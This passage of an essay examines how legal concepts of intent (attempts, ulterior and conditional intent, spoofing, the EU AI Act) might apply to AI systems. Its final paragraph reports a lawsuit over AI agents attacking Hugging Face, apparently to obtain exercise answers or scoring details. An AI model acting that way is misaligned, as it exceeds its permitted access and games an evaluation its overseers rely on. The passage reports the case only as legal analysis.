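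Neither definition meets the requirement about side effects, but Ashton's formula can be added to either. The other real difference between them concerns commitment. Only the 2024 definition covers an agent's later steps, but it assumes the agent is committed to them.

### Attempts and intentions about later acts

Courts often have to judge people who have not finished what they set out to do. Under England's Criminal Attempts Act 1981, someone who intends to commit an offence is guilty of an attempt only after doing something "more than merely preparatory". If the police arrest Bob on Wednesday for planning Friday's fire, his petrol is evidence of a plan, but buying it was probably only preparation. The law therefore uses both concepts of intention, because a court needs evidence of the plan to understand what Bob was doing, and an action close enough to the crime to punish.

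Whether a defendant is guilty of an attempt depends on the facts as the defendant believed them to be, but on the law as it actually is. Ashton describes the case of Taaffe, who carried cannabis into Britain thinking it was currency, and wrongly believed that importing currency was illegal. He was not guilty, because what he thought he was doing was lawful. In a causal model, we would use Taaffe's beliefs about the package but the actual law.

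Lawyers call an intention to do something later an *ulterior intent*. On Ashton's definition, an agent has one if there is a foreseeable situation in which it would act with the intention of causing a result, and it is already committed to acting that way if the situation arises. In an example Ashton takes from the legal scholar John Child, two hunters agree that one of them will shoot whatever comes out of the bushes. If the shooter can't tell whether it is a person, he is at most reckless about killing someone. But if they agree that he will shoot even when he recognises a person, he is guilty of murder if he does so, and his companion is guilty of conspiracy.

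This definition suits software because a policy already specifies what the program will do in each situation. An assessor can look for situations in which the program would act in order to cause harm, without waiting for one to arise. Ashton infers from the 1981 Act that a program with such a policy might already be committing a crime when someone deploys it, assuming the law could treat a program as a criminal. This inference seems hasty, because a court could hold that deployment is merely preparatory.

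All of a program's intentions are conditional in this way, and so are many human ones. In *Holloway v. United States*, a carjacker argued that he had not intended to kill because he would have killed only if the driver refused to hand over the keys. The Supreme Court rejected this defence. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a conditional purpose also counts, unless the condition removes the harm that the law is meant to prevent. For example, someone who enters a house meaning to take a painting only if it is his own does not have the purpose of stealing.

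### The case against looking for intent in machines

No court can convict a program today, but Ashton argues that a program's intentions may still matter to a court as evidence about its owner. An owner who could have tested for a harmful intention and chose not to would find it harder to plead ignorance.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that current AI programs lack intentions of the human kind, so a law that requires intent might let the people who use these programs escape liability. Instead, they would hold those people to objective standards, such as reasonable care in designing, training and supervising a program.

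Ayres and Balkin's main argument concerns why the law asks about a person's state of mind. In the United States, a public figure suing for defamation has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This protects people who might otherwise be too frightened to speak. A program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence, so the reason for the requirement does not apply to it. If a language model invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person, Ayres and Balkin would treat the model as a product, rather than compare it to a malicious journalist, and ask whether its designers took reasonable steps to prevent such output.

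Where a law does require intent, Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Ashton recounts that English law took a similar approach to people in a 1961 decision, which treated the natural and foreseeable consequences of an action as intended, but soon abandoned it because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. Ayres and Balkin can reply that this line matters less when nobody faces prison. But the presumption still makes it impossible to separate a program's aims from its side effects.

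In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) take a middle position, arguing that legal intent has never been just a matter of someone's inner state. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Gervais and Nay would similarly let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, while holding the people behind it responsible. A behavioural test for intention fits this view well because it makes no claim about consciousness.

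### Tracing the human intentions

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, looks for intention in the people who make and use a system. People choose what the system will optimise and select its training data, a company decides where to deploy it, a user writes a prompt, and someone is responsible for watching for harm afterwards. Hilbert argues that this chain of human choices is unbroken in every existing system, and would break only if a system could replace its own objectives with ones independent of human input. Hilbert therefore concludes that courts should divide responsibility according to how specific each person's intention was and how foreseeable the harm was.

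However, someone can intend to build a system without intending everything it does. A developer who rewards a recommender for watch time intends people to watch, but intends them to become addicted only if addiction was part of the plan. Hilbert accepts that people seldom intend the specific harm, and bases liability on whether they could foresee that *kind* of harm. In legal terms, most of the people in the chain would be reckless or negligent.

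Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The manufacturer of an ordinary die chooses the odds but not the result of any roll. Suppose five identical rolls in a row cause an injury. The chance of this is 1 in 1,296, or about 0.08%, so the manufacturer can hardly be said to know that a particular buyer will be hurt. But if 10,000 buyers each roll five times, the chance that at least one is hurt is 1 − (1295/1296)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 99.96%.

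This creates a difficulty for Ashton's formula. With a threshold of 0.95, it implies that the manufacturer obliquely intends *somebody* to be hurt, although no individual buyer's probability of injury is close to that. By the same reasoning, every large carmaker obliquely intends fatal accidents. For products with millions of users, it makes more sense to ask whether the risk was justified, as courts do in cases of recklessness and negligence.

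### Offences that intent defines

Objective standards work best when the harm is recognisable without knowing anyone's purpose, as with a death or a false accusation. Ashton and Franklin point out that for some offences, the conduct is wrong because of the intent behind it. Competition law often prohibits conduct intended to drive rivals out of business, and definitions of fraud commonly require an intention that the victim believe something false. If courts refuse to identify intent in algorithms, they cannot enforce these laws against conduct that an algorithm chose.

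*Spoofing*, for example, is placing orders on a financial market with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Suppose two trading programs each place a large order to sell and cancel it a second later. The first placed the order to push the price down so that it could buy cheaply. The second placed it to sell, but cancelled when new information arrived. If both programs could foresee that a large order would lower the price, a presumption that they intended foreseeable consequences would treat them alike.

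The guarantee test can distinguish the two programs. If the lower price is worth 5 to the first program and the risk of having to complete the sale reduces that value by 1, placing the order is worth 4. If the price were guaranteed to fall anyway, not placing the order would be worth 5, so the program would not place it. This means that it placed the order to lower the price. The second program would gain nothing from a guaranteed fall in the price, because its aim was to sell. An investigator with a copy of each program could check this in a simulated market.

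When someone writes a program's rules by hand, a court can sometimes examine the programmer's state of mind in place of the program's. In *Quoine v B2C2*, which Ashton describes, a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led to trades at about 250 times the market rate. A programmer had set that price nine months earlier as a precaution for when market data was missing. The Singapore Court of Appeal asked what he had known when he wrote the program, and found no proof that he had designed it to exploit other people's mistakes. If a program learned its own strategy, there may be no moment when a programmer wrote the rules for a court to examine.

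Ayres and Balkin could answer that legislators should rewrite these offences. They cite a US Senate bill from December 2023 that would have dropped the intent requirement for some securities law violations involving AI, making people liable unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. But a firm cannot take reasonable steps to prevent spoofing unless it can tell which cancelled orders are spoofing.

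### Objectives, effects and foreseeable harm

Recent law mostly avoids making liability depend on a machine's purpose. An early draft of the European Union's AI Act would have prohibited systems that use subliminal techniques "in order to" distort people's behaviour and so harm them. The final Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

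In a causal model, showing an "objective" requires something like the guarantee test, while showing an "effect" requires only a test of causation. A regulator who can prove the effect therefore doesn't have to prove that anyone wanted it. But the Act still describes some of the techniques as "purposefully" manipulative. If a recommender learned to exploit people's weaknesses without being instructed to, it could be unclear whose purpose that word refers to.

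American courts have also applied the law to AI companies without deciding what their systems intended. Hilbert describes cases that rely on product liability and on the law of agency, which makes people responsible for those who act on their behalf. The state of mind of the people in charge can still matter. In a case about the design of social media, a jury awarded punitive damages after finding that Meta and Google had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud".

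California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This claim concerns what the company should have anticipated, so it does not depend on whether the agents wanted answers to the exercises or information about how OpenAI would score them. Their motive could still help show which safeguards would have worked. For example, if they attacked because they misunderstood the scoring, explaining it clearly might have removed their reason to attack.
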